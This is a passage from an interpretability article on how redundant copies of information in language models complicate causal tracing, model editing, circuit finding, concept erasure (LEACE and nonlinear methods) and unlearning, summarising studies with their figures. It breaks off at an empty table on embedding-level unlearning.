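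The search for such a set of layers starts at the embedding and repeatedly makes the longest upward jump that keeps the model's answer right. In the researchers' example, jumping from the embedding to layer 5 makes the model wrongly answer "English", but jumping to layer 4 works. The next jump goes from layer 4 to layer 8. The search stops when the name needs no more processing. The resulting set is minimal in that every layer in it is needed, though a shorter set could exist.

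Hochman and colleagues looked for an alternative set by letting the same search continue past the point found by locking, up to the last layer. This search found a different set for 80.1% of the 2,000 prompts in Llama 3.1 8B and 82.7% in Qwen3 8B. The table gives averages, with layers numbered from 0.

| | Llama, first set | Llama, alternative | Qwen, first set | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
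| Steps, counting the embedding | 5.9 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 10.5 |
| Layers skipped | 0.7 | 6.5 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| Last layer needed | 4.6 | 13.9 | 8.0 | 18.1 |
| Sets that must also pass information to later tokens | 50.1% | 80.6% | 63.8% | 82.4% |

The first sets often consisted of consecutive layers starting from the bottom. Only 33.1% of the first sets in Llama skipped any layer, compared with 78.6% in Qwen. The alternative sets skipped many more layers and ended at much higher layers, so the model can often produce the fact even when Merkel's vector misses much of its usual early processing.

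The researchers also built hybrid sets by joining the start of a first set to the end of the matching alternative. At least one hybrid worked for 35.4% of prompts in Llama and 32.8% in Qwen. For these prompts, layers from the alternative can therefore take over partway through from layers in the first set. The two sets differ in length, so the alternative may need several layers to do what one layer does in the first set.

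An alternative set only has to differ from the first one, so the two can share layers, and these percentages don't show that the model stores four fifths of its facts twice. More of the alternative sets also depended on passing information to later tokens, where part of the computation may happen. However, the search tried only one route at a time and could easily have missed other sets that work. Hochman and colleagues consider their count a lower bound on redundancy, and suggest that this redundancy helps explain why edits to a fact can succeed at layers that tracing doesn't pick out.

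The location of the alternative sets also depends on the method. When the researchers filled the skipped layers with earlier Merkel vectors instead of Gates's, the average number of steps in Llama's alternative sets barely changed, from 9.5 to 9.0, but the average last layer needed rose from 13.9 to 17.7. They suggest that Gates's vectors make the model produce the fact sooner, to override the conflicting information.

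Hochman and colleagues also caution that these sets may be idle in a normal run. The intervention shows that the deeper layers can produce the fact from a vector that has missed earlier processing. In a normal run, the vector they receive usually contains the fact already, and they may add nothing to it. They could be dormant backups or, in the researchers' words, "degenerate remnants of the training process". To find out whether these layers repeat the computation in normal runs, researchers would have to check whether they write "speaks German" into the stream again when it is already there.

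## Why copies make information hard to locate

When a model can read "German" from several positions, or produce it with several sets of layers, a test that changes one place at a time can mislead. Researchers either damage one place in a normal run to test whether it is necessary (removal), or repair one place in a damaged run to test whether it is sufficient (restoration). Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call these tests noising and denoising.

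### Two copies and two halves

A model given the prompt "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is" might hold a full copy of "speaks German" in each of the vectors at "Merkel" and "tongue", with the last position able to use either. If we remove one copy, the model still answers "German", but if we remove both, it fails. If we instead damage the whole run, for example by adding noise to the name, restoring either copy brings the answer back. A researcher who only removed one copy at a time would therefore conclude that neither position matters, even though restoring one at a time would suggest that each position holds the fact.

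The results reverse if each position holds half of the information, as in the exclusive-or pair. Removing either half destroys the answer, and restoring only one half doesn't help. Heimersheim and Nanda compare copied information to an OR gate and split information to an AND gate. In their invented example of an AND gate, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A previous-token head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the combination. Removing the head, the neuron or either word destroys the answer, but the neuron is the only one of these that brings the answer back when restored alone.

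Real models have AND cases too. Hochman and colleagues took the vector at a name from the layer where the name needs no more processing and inserted it into all higher layers, while the lower layers received another name's vectors. Llama still failed on 44.5% of prompts and Qwen on 56%. In these cases, the answer also depended on what the lower layers had passed on.

Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide the credit between places. Let v(S) be 1 if the model answers correctly when only the places in S are intact, and 0 otherwise. A place's Shapley value is the amount it adds to v when we restore the places one by one, averaged over every possible order. With two places, A and B, this is

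φ(A) = ½·[v(A) − v(∅)] + ½·[v(A,B) − v(B)]

The first bracket is the effect of restoring A alone, and the second is the effect of removing A alone. They are 1 and 0 for two copies, and 0 and 1 for two halves, so A gets half the credit in both cases. This division is fair, but it doesn't show whether A is a copy or a half. The interaction, v(A,B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅), distinguishes the two cases. The table also includes additive contributions, since *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes a third type of gate, the ADDER.

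| | Two full copies (OR) | Two halves (AND) | Contributions that add up (ADDER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one place | answer survives | answer lost | half the score lost |
| Remove both | answer lost | answer lost | answer lost |
| Restore one place in a damaged run | answer returns | no effect | half the score returns |
| Shapley value of each place | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Interaction | −1 | +1 | 0 |

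With ten full copies, each gets a tenth of the credit, so the fact seems only weakly represented at each location. The exact calculation also quickly becomes impossible, because the 231 vectors in the grid for the Merkel prompt have about 3 × 10⁶⁹ subsets.

When a feature persists across layers at a single token position, restoring it at any one of those layers repairs a corrupted run, and removing it at any one harms the output, at least until attention has read the feature. Every layer that carries the feature can therefore look both necessary and sufficient, although only one of them wrote it.

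### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, the best-known restoration test. It uses three runs of a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". In the first run, the researchers save every vector. In the second, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, so the model usually gets the answer wrong. In the third, they add the same noise but restore one saved vector at one position and layer, then let the model compute the rest. The rise in the probability of "Seattle" from the second run to the third is that vector's indirect effect.

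Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring only the vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points, almost half. Restoring only MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring only attention outputs recovered 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject. They also conjectured that any of these layers could store a given fact equally well.

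To test this, they developed an editing method called rank-one model editing (ROME). It treats the second weight matrix W of an MLP as a lookup table that turns a key k, which stands for the subject, into a value v. ROME first finds a value that makes the model give a new answer, such as "Paris" for the Space Needle. It then changes the matrix to

W′ = W + Λ·(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

where C summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text, and the vector Λ is chosen so that W′k = v. The edit changes one matrix in one layer, and it usually works. That seemed to confirm that tracing had found the right place.

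### Edits work almost anywhere

Would the edit have worked just as well in other layers? Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this fact by fact, using 652 facts that the 28-layer GPT-J knew. They traced each fact by restoring MLP outputs in windows of five layers. They then edited the same fact at nine different layers and scored each edit by how much of the possible gain in the new answer's probability it achieved:

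rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work better at layers with large tracing effects. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

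These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. The stronger evidence comes from the other experiments by Hase and colleagues, which covered four editing methods and five goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In those experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. Much of the variance remained unexplained, but tracing accounted for at most another 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the editing task copied its setup by making the model give the right answer despite noise added to the subject. The main result also held for GPT-2 XL, a second dataset and a different method of locating facts. All these experiments used short factual prompts and models that are small by current standards.

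### Explanations for the mismatch

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. In that case, many layers could store a fact, though only some do. A case study in *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) fits this account. GPT-2 XL completes "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa", and the logit lens first ranks "South" highest at layer 42 of 48. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the answer to "Germany", the new answer already ranked highest at layer 24. So the edit seems to add a strong early signal instead of replacing the old fact in its usual place.

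Hase and colleagues themselves raise a difficulty with this idea. Later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones, so it should matter where information enters the stream. Meng and colleagues based their conjecture partly on a finding that layers can be swapped with little effect, but Hase and colleagues cite evidence that arbitrary swaps do great damage.

Hochman and colleagues offer another explanation, based on distributed computation. Producing a fact takes several steps across several layers, and an edit succeeds if it changes a step that the fact requires, even if the knowledge isn't stored there. Two earlier results bear on this explanation. Editing five layers at once didn't bring the editing and tracing results into closer agreement, although it should have if facts were simply spread over a few neighboring layers. The results were also nearly the same for facts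 whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

The depth of successful edits also counts against this explanation. In Llama and Qwen, the name needed no more processing after about layers 5 and 8 respectively, on average, but ROME still worked at layer 25 of GPT-J. If GPT-J is similar, an edit that late can hardly be changing a required step in processing the name, so overriding is the better explanation. A direct test would be to edit each fact at layers inside and outside its minimal set and compare the success rates.

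Part of the mismatch may also arise because tracing tests which vectors carry a fact, while editing changes weights. The vector at layer 15 combines the outputs of all earlier layers, so a large effect there doesn't identify the weights that produced it.

The traced layer isn't very stable either. Benz and colleagues traced the location of the Eiffel Tower in GPT-2 XL with three wordings:

| Prompt, completed with "Paris" | Traced layer |
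|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |

The first and third prompts are identical up to the end of the name. Because of the causal mask, the vectors at "Eiffel Tower" must be identical too, so the move from layer 16 to layer 20 must come from how later positions use those vectors or from the random noise, not from where the vectors hold the fact. If many layers can supply a fact almost equally well, small changes like these may change which layer ranks highest. These are only a handful of examples, but they are a good reason to trace several wordings before choosing a layer.

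### The decisive position moves

Copies also make it hard to tell which token position holds a piece of information. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, used pairs of prompts such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the" and the same text with "actor" in place of "linguist". They moved one vector at a time from one run to the other. The swap changed the answer at the subject in the early layers and at the final token in the late layers.

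Once attention has copied the subject to the end of the prompt, a change at "linguist" comes too late to affect the output. We therefore can't say which position holds the subject without specifying the layer.

In between, there may be no single decisive position. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images as well as text. They showed it four panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and asked "What is the letter inside the star?" The prompt ended with "Answer:", so the model had to give the letter next. In a second run, the panels, letters and requested shape were all different. The researchers moved a vector from one run to the other and used the new answer to infer what information the vector carried. For example, if it carried the location of the right panel, the model gave the letter at that location in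 the image from the run that received the vector.

Moving the vector at "star" transferred the location in 36% of cases at layer 20, and moving the vector at the colon transferred it in 79% of cases at layer 24. Seven tokens lie between "star" and the colon, including the question mark and the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Moving the vector at any one of these seven had no effect on the answer at any layer.

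Yet these tokens do carry the location, as the attention-blocking experiments show:

| Attention to "star" blocked from | Answers still right |
|---|---|
| the colon only | 99.7% |
| the seven tokens in between only | 90.6% |
| both | 25.3% |

This is the OR pattern. The location reaches the colon directly and also through the tokens in between, and either route is usually enough.

Gandikota and colleagues conclude that the traveling state is spread over several tokens. Each token could hold a part of it, or several could hold weak copies that have an effect only in combination. The results of a further experiment fit the second possibility better. The researchers let the 16 heads that bring the location to the colon read values from the other run. When the heads read only the value at "star" from that run, the location changed in 47% of cases. It changed in 10% when they read only the value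 at the question mark, and in at most 0.2% for any other single token. When they read all of these values from the other run, it changed in 87.5%. Heads add up the values they read, so the answer may change only once the new location outweighs the old one.

This kind of test is more likely than causal tracing to miss a copy. In causal tracing, noise has destroyed most of the other copies, so they don't counteract the one that is restored. When researchers move a vector between two intact runs, the copies they leave unchanged still push the model toward the old answer, so a position can hold a usable copy and still fail the test.

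### Readable early, effective late

Probes can also point to the wrong layer. Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, studied whether Llama-3.3-70B represents how expert its conversation partner is. They had the model write 28 conversations between pairs of characters planning a research project. The characters ranged from a high-school student to a professor, but none stated their credentials. A probe then predicted which of four levels the partner had, using the vector just before the model's next turn. Its accuracy peaked at 79% at layer 8 of 80 and fell to near chance (25%) by layer 40.

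The researchers then took pairs of conversations that differed only in one participant's expertise and added the difference between their vectors to one run. They measured how far this moved the last layer's vector toward the other expertise level, on a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 is a complete transfer. The effect was 0.01 at layer 8, where the probe worked best, but reached 0.86 at layer 36 and exceeded 0.90 from layer 40 onward. Random vectors of the same length produced no comparable rise.

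Okamoto and Sarti conclude that the model represents its partner's expertise well before the representation has any causal effect. But the information at layer 8 could be in use and still appear to have no effect, because the model can replace it with another copy. The partner's earlier messages still show the original level of expertise, and the model has more than 70 attention layers after layer 8 in which to read them again.

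The method itself also partly produces the large effects in later layers, because the added difference contains everything that distinguishes the two conversations at that position, and fewer layers remain to change it. The main measure relies on a probe at the last layer, although probes in the upper half of the model could hardly read expertise. But a second measure that used no probe showed the same transition. Removing the expertise signal at layer 8 from every position at once would better test whether the model uses it. The study covers one model and a small set of conversations, which the same model wrote.

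### How stable are the circuits that researchers find?

Many studies combine such tests to find a circuit, a small set of components that together produce a behavior. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) asked whether different examples of a task produce the same circuit, and whether that circuit is specific to the task. They studied five models and six tasks, including addition and science questions. They found circuits using EAP-IG and RelP, two fast methods that estimate the effect of removing each component.

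The researchers defined each example's circuit as its top 10% of units, and a task's circuit as the units that appeared in at least half of its examples' circuits. Consistency is the share of a typical example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. Specificity is how much more accuracy the model loses on a task when researchers ablate that task's circuit instead of another task's.

| Unit | Consistency, EAP-IG | Consistency, RelP | Specificity, EAP-IG | Specificity, RelP |
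|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Single MLP neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLPs are stable, but ablating another task's circuit hurts performance on a task almost as much as ablating its own. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were whole MLPs, which probably do work that every task needs. Circuits of neurons are much more task-specific, but few neurons recur from one example to the next. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits built from sparse autoencoder features behaved much like the neuron circuits.

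The choice of method affects which components a circuit contains more than the choice of task does. For the same task, the two methods' circuits of heads and MLPs shared only 23% of their combined components, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

Redundancy could explain some of the low consistency of neurons that Li and Subramani found. If several neurons can supply the same information, a method might pick a different one for each example. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* makes a related argument that circuits change between runs because of OR gates that standard methods only partly detect. But different examples may also need different neurons, especially when the questions draw on different facts. Li and Subramani didn't test for copies, so their result is weak evidence of redundancy.

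### Procedures that cope with copies

The easiest improvement is to report both removal and restoration. If restoring a component recovers the behavior but removing it does little damage, there is probably a copy elsewhere. If removing it does damage but restoring it alone doesn't recover the behavior, it probably works together with another component. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* adds both kinds of test to existing circuit-finding methods and reports that this recovers more complete circuits with little extra computation. Perfect OR gates may also be rare. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that self-repair is usually incomplete, so removing an important component tends to have a detectable effect.

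Testing places as a set helps when each has too weak an effect alone. Gandikota and colleagues ranked all 1,152 heads on one group of examples, chose the size of the set on a second group and measured its effect on a third. At the token "star", the outputs of 16 heads were enough to transfer the location in 86% of cases. But when the researchers stopped these heads and two related ones from reading the image, 85% of answers were still right. Blocking every head at that token cut this to 40%. So the smallest set that can change an answer may include only a fraction of the components that contribute to it.

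Their search for the source of the letter itself is an example of repeated ablation. At the colon, 32 heads read the letter from the image, but the model was still right 88% of the time when these heads were blocked from doing so. The researchers kept them blocked and searched all 1,152 heads again for replacements, but found no set at the colon that had taken over. The letter came from the tokens between the image and the colon, which had already read it from the image. Blocking only those tokens from reading the image left 96% of answers right, while blocking both them and the 32 heads left 2.6% right.

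When several places hold full copies of the information, removing any one of them doesn't change the answer, so a search that ranks places by removal scores them all zero and fails at its first step. It's better to take a damaged run, list every place that repairs it when restored, and then remove the whole list from a normal run. If the model still gives the same answer, there must be another source, and the search can continue with the first set still removed. This takes far fewer runs than testing every subset. The search also needs an ordinary removal sweep to find places that only work together.

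Another option is EAP-IG, which averages the effect of small changes at several points between a damaged input and a normal one. Suppose two copies have strengths a and b, and the answer's score is min(1, a + b). In a normal run, both strengths are 1, so a small change to either has no effect. If both strengths rise together from 0 to 1, a small change affects the score only until both reach 0.5. Each copy therefore gets a score of 0.5, the same as its Shapley value. Real networks are more complicated than this example, and the 23% overlap between EAP-IG and RelP is a reason not to rely on either alone.

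Failures after removing a large set are hard to interpret, since a model that has lost enough components will fail at anything. Gandikota and colleagues and Li and Subramani therefore compare each set with random sets of the same size. In one case, 16 heads carry the location to the colon. When the researchers blocked these heads from reading the text, only 8% of answers were still right, compared with 99.8% when they blocked 16 random heads from the same layers.

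## Why copies make information hard to remove

Removing information from a language model can mean concept erasure or unlearning. In concept erasure, researchers edit the vectors of a running model so that probes can no longer detect a feature, such as each word's part of speech. The weights stay the same, and the usual aim is to learn whether the model relies on the feature. In unlearning, researchers change the weights so that the model permanently loses some knowledge, such as how to make a dangerous virus. Copies of the information make both harder, but many failures have another cause.

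### From repeated projection to LEACE

If a model uses a feature, erasing it should make the model's predictions worse. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested BERT this way, using iterative nullspace projection to erase features. This method trains a linear classifier to read the feature, removes the directions the classifier relies on, and repeats the process on what is left until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label.

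The method removed 264 directions from the 768-dimensional vectors in BERT's last layer to erase information about 12 coarse parts of speech. Accuracy at predicting words fell from 94% to 62%, while removing 264 random directions lowered it only to 90%. For dependency labels, which give each word's grammatical role, the method removed 738 directions. Accuracy fell to 7%, but removing 738 random directions also lowered it to 12%, so we learn little about the labels themselves.

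So many directions have to be removed mostly because the method is inefficient, not because each vector holds hundreds of copies of the feature. *LEACE* (2023), by Belrose and other colleagues, introduced a method of the same name that erased 18 parts of speech from BERT's vectors and reduced their rank by only 17. In the same test, repeated projection reduced the rank by 360 and still left part of speech partly readable.

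LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) rests on a simple condition. No linear classifier can do better than ignoring the vector if, and only if, every class has the same average vector. A linear classifier's average score for a class is its score for the class's average vector, so if the averages are equal, the classifier has nothing to work with. For a yes-or-no feature with an invertible covariance matrix Σ, the LEACE formula simplifies to

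r(h) = h − d·[dᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d]

Here μ is the average of all the vectors and d is the difference between the two class averages. The fraction estimates how strongly h expresses the feature, and the formula subtracts that amount of d.

Suppose the stream holds two numbers and our data contain four people, two of whom speak German. The classifier that best separates the German speakers from the others subtracts the second number from the first, so repeated projection first removes the direction (1, −1).

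| Person | Original vector | After one round of projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| German speaker A | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 1) |
| German speaker B | (0, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, −1) |
| Other speaker C | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
| Other speaker D | (−2, −1) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1, −1) |

After one round of projection, the German speakers still have a higher average than the others. A second round removes the only direction left and turns every vector into (0, 0). LEACE makes the averages equal in one step and keeps the difference between A and B, which may represent something unrelated to language.

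Belrose's team proved that LEACE changes the vectors the least, in mean squared distance, of all the linear maps (with a constant added) that meet the condition. The guarantee applies to the distribution of vectors used to fit the map, so the feature could still be detectable in vectors from a different kind of text.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran the BERT experiments with three methods. Mean projection removes one direction per class, based on the class averages. The table shows BERT's word-prediction accuracy after they erased information about 45 fine-grained parts of speech. Its accuracy before erasure was 94.1%.

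| Method | Directions removed | Accuracy after erasure | Accuracy with random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated projection | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |

Unlike the other two methods, repeated projection couldn't show that BERT used part of speech, because removing random directions did more damage than erasing part of speech.

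### How an erased feature comes back

LEACE makes a feature unreadable only in the vectors it cleans. In the earlier example "Angela Merkel speaks", a head copied "speaks German" into the fourth number at "speaks". That number became 1.8, and it would have stayed at 0 for someone who doesn't speak German. If half the people in our data speak German, LEACE sets the number to the average, 0.9, for everyone. But a similar head in the next layer can read the uncleaned vector at "Merkel" and write the feature at "speaks" again.

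| Fourth number at "speaks" | German speaker | Anyone else |
|---|---|---|
| After the first head | 1.8 | 0 |
| After LEACE at "speaks" only | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| After a similar head in the next layer | 2.7 | 0.9 |

The gap is 1.8 again, the same as before the erasure. Erasing the language information from the vector at "Merkel" before the second head reads it would prevent this. But that vector would still identify Angela Merkel, so an MLP in a later layer could recompute her language.

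Elazar and colleagues found that part-of-speech information returned in BERT after they erased it. They erased it from every word's vector at one layer, let the later layers run, and trained new probes on those layers. Erasing it at any of the first seven layers lowered the new probes' accuracy by only 6 to 13 points compared with probes on the intact model. Erasing it in the upper half lowered accuracy by 17 to 46 points.

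Copies at other words can't easily explain why part of speech reappeared in later layers, because the researchers erased it from every token except BERT's special markers. More likely, the later layers worked it out again from the word itself, since a vector that identifies "the" is enough to tell that it's a determiner. BERT couldn't do this when the researchers hid the word and made it guess from context. In that setting, erasing part of speech at the second layer left probes on the later layers with 33% to 42% accuracy, close to the 32% that comes from always guessing the most common label. But the method also removes many other directions, so it may have damaged the context that BERT needed.

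Later layers may recompute erased information, which makes one result from *LEACE* harder to interpret. Belrose's team erased part-of-speech information at one layer of BERT at a time, with the words visible. The damage was mild up to layer 8 and greatest at layer 11 of 12, and they suggest that the feature's causal effect is concentrated in layer 11. But the same pattern would appear if BERT used the feature throughout and later layers repaired the early erasures, because only one layer is left to repair an erasure at layer 11.

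### Erasing a feature at every layer

Belrose's team also developed concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer. It first applies LEACE to the vectors entering the first layer and runs that layer on the edited vectors. It then fits a new LEACE map to the layer's output, applies it, and repeats the process for each later layer.

We fit each map after cleaning the layers below it, because cleaning one layer changes the vectors in every layer above it. Fitting all the maps to the intact model and switching them on together would be simpler, but the maps may then no longer match the vectors. For example, suppose a backup component in layer 5 writes "noun" along a new direction only when the usual signal is missing. In the intact model, that direction contains nothing about nouns, so a map fitted there does not erase it. A map fitted after we erase the usual signal in layer 4 does, because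 the backup component is then writing "noun" along that direction.

The researchers scrubbed part of speech from seven LLaMA and Pythia models. They used about 4 million tokens to fit the maps and another 4 million to test them. As a control, they erased a random subspace of the same rank at every layer. The table shows prediction error in bits per byte of text. The last column is the error of a predictor that uses only each token's overall frequency.

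| Model | Intact | Random erasure | Part of speech scrubbed | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

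Erasing part-of-speech information raised LLaMA 7B's perplexity per byte (2 to the power of the error) from 1.6 to 3.3. Random erasure had almost no effect, so the damage didn't come simply from removing a few dimensions. Belrose's team concludes that these models rely heavily on part of speech.

I think the figures overstate how much the models rely on part of speech. Three of the Pythia models did worse than the predictor that ignores context. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still be able to use token frequencies, so scrubbing must have disrupted other things too. Small side effects can add up over dozens of layers, and random erasure doesn't control for this well, because models rely less on random directions than on those related to grammar. The figures also depend on the erasure method. SAL, an earlier method, raised the error of LLaMA 7B to 3.24.

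Scrubbing every layer did far more damage than erasing one layer of BERT, as we would expect if models restore what a single erasure removes. The comparison is loose because only BERT's input included the words to be predicted.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

LEACE makes the average vector the same for each group, but the vectors can still encode the feature. Suppose the vectors for German speakers are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those for everyone else are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing. But the product of the two numbers is 1 for every German speaker and −1 for everyone else. An MLP can learn this difference, so the model might still use the feature.

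Averages can also match overall but differ within subgroups. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) checks for this by training separate linear probes within each class of the main task. It also uses a nonlinear probe and warns that its linear leakage results don't guarantee complete removal.

The goal of nonlinear erasure is to make the whole distribution of vectors the same for every class. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) first apply LEACE, then train a projection that reduces the remaining distance between the distributions. They tested this on BERT vectors for about 400,000 short biographies, erasing the person's gender while trying to preserve the profession.

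| Dimensions kept | Gender accuracy, nonlinear probe | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 768 | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Guessing | 53.5% | 33.5% |

Almost completely blocking nonlinear probes from detecting gender reduced profession accuracy by at least 14 points. On a similar set of biographies, LEACE blocked linear classifiers from detecting gender while reducing profession accuracy by only 2 points. Some loss is unavoidable because gender and profession are correlated in the data.

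More recent methods try to reduce the damage. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) erase a feature gradually and track the damage at each stage. They found that erasure does less damage to vectors from more capable models, which separate features better. But their method can change a vector's length, which makes it hard to put the result back into a running model.

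In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) keep each vector's original length and move it only in directions in which natural vectors vary. They retrain their nonlinear probe every eight rounds, because a new probe can find traces of the feature that the old one missed. They tested the method on 13 language models and on images, and their best version outperformed Akbari and colleagues' method under the same limits on damage. Earlier nonlinear methods offer few guarantees of complete erasure, according to *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026).

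The leftover information is in the same vector that the researchers cleaned, so copies at other positions and layers don't explain it. The cause is the erasure method, or perhaps the difficulty of the task itself. Belrose's team conjectures that we can't stop every nonlinear function from recovering the information without damaging the vectors, unless we know in detail how the data arose.

### Does unlearned knowledge come back?

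The usual test of unlearning is to retrain the model briefly and see whether the knowledge returns. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a version that avoids teaching the model the tested facts again. They collected facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. After unlearning all of them, they retrained the model on 628 and tested it on the other 157. If accuracy on those 157 recovered, the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

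They applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B. One raised the model's error on the unwanted facts, another trained it on wrong answers, and RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) disturbed its internal vectors on the unwanted topic. They then calculated

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

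For facts learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% for every method when unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Guessing gives 25% accuracy on questions with four options, so the share of knowledge recovered is slightly lower than the rate. For example, if the original model scored 80%, a rate of 88% would mean recovering about 83% of its lead over guessing.

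Retraining brought the unwanted facts back even when RMU, an unlearning method, was strengthened until accuracy on other material fell to 25%.

Copies aren't needed to explain this recovery, although unlearning could have destroyed one copy of each fact and retraining could have taught the model to use another. In one experiment, Deeb and Roger taught a model invented birthdays by training only the lower half of its layers, then froze that half and unlearned the birthdays by training only the upper half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining quickly restored it to 83%. The frozen lower half still held the birthdays, which the upper half had learned to suppress.

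Other studies suggest that ordinary unlearning often works in a similar way. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes neurons that learn to suppress the unwanted knowledge instead of removing it. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found that unlearning changed the vectors sharply only in the last third of the layers. It hardly changed them in earlier layers, though the change there was somewhat larger for Chinese.

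*Representational Inertia* (2026) inserted the original model's vectors into unlearned models, one layer at a time. With the unlearning method RMU, accuracy on 100 biology questions returned to its original level when the vectors came from layer 6, even though two edited layers, 7 and 8, still processed them. So those two layers don't block the knowledge when they receive normal vectors. With another method, ELM, accuracy returned gradually, and only after the inserted vectors had bypassed nearly all the edited layers. Neither result proves that the unlearned model still had the knowledge, because the inserted vectors may have supplied it.

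The best evidence that a model can reach a fact by several routes comes from indirect questions. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tried to recover unlearned facts with direct questions and with indirect ones, which combine several facts. For five unlearning methods, the indirect questions recovered more in most of the models. Unlearning had apparently blocked the direct route and left others open. But several routes can lead to one stored fact, so this doesn't show that the model stores multiple copies of it.

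Newly learned facts were easier to remove. When Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on invented birthdays in the ordinary way and then unlearned them, the recovery rate stayed below 35% for two of the methods but was still high for RMU. They suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. Facts from pretraining may also have more copies, because the model may have seen them in many contexts, but the experiment can't separate these two explanations.

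A low recovery rate after retraining doesn't guarantee that the information was removed. Deeb and Roger point out that if each fact were hidden in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not recover the others. Examining the model's internal vectors may also help identify knowledge that could still be recovered. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) found that attacks recovered unlearned knowledge more often when more of it remained in a model's vectors.

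### Knowledge left in the token embeddings

An unlearning method can also fail because it edits too few places. Many change only the MLPs. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, argue that these methods miss knowledge in the token embeddings. For instance, the embedding of "Hogwarts" may link the word to Harry Potter before any layer has run.

Their method, EMBER, starts with 300 sentences about the concept and 300 neutral ones. It writes the embeddings of all the tokens in these sentences as sums of shared directions. An automatic filter and a language model then pick out the directions that belong to the concept. EMBER changes only tokens that occur in the concept sentences and not in the neutral ones:

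new embedding = old embedding − δ·(the part along the concept's directions)

The researchers tested EMBER on Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, alone and combined with methods that edit the MLPs. They erased 18 concepts, including Harry Potter, golf, World War II, uranium and heroin, and asked 50 test questions about each. They then retrained the models on paragraphs that discussed each concept but left out the answers. The table shows average accuracy for Llama. CRISP is an existing method, and SNMF is the researchers' own method for editing MLPs. The first three columns are for multiple-choice questions, where random guessing would score 25%.

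| Method | Concept, after erasure | Concept, after retraining | Similar topics | Similar topics, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
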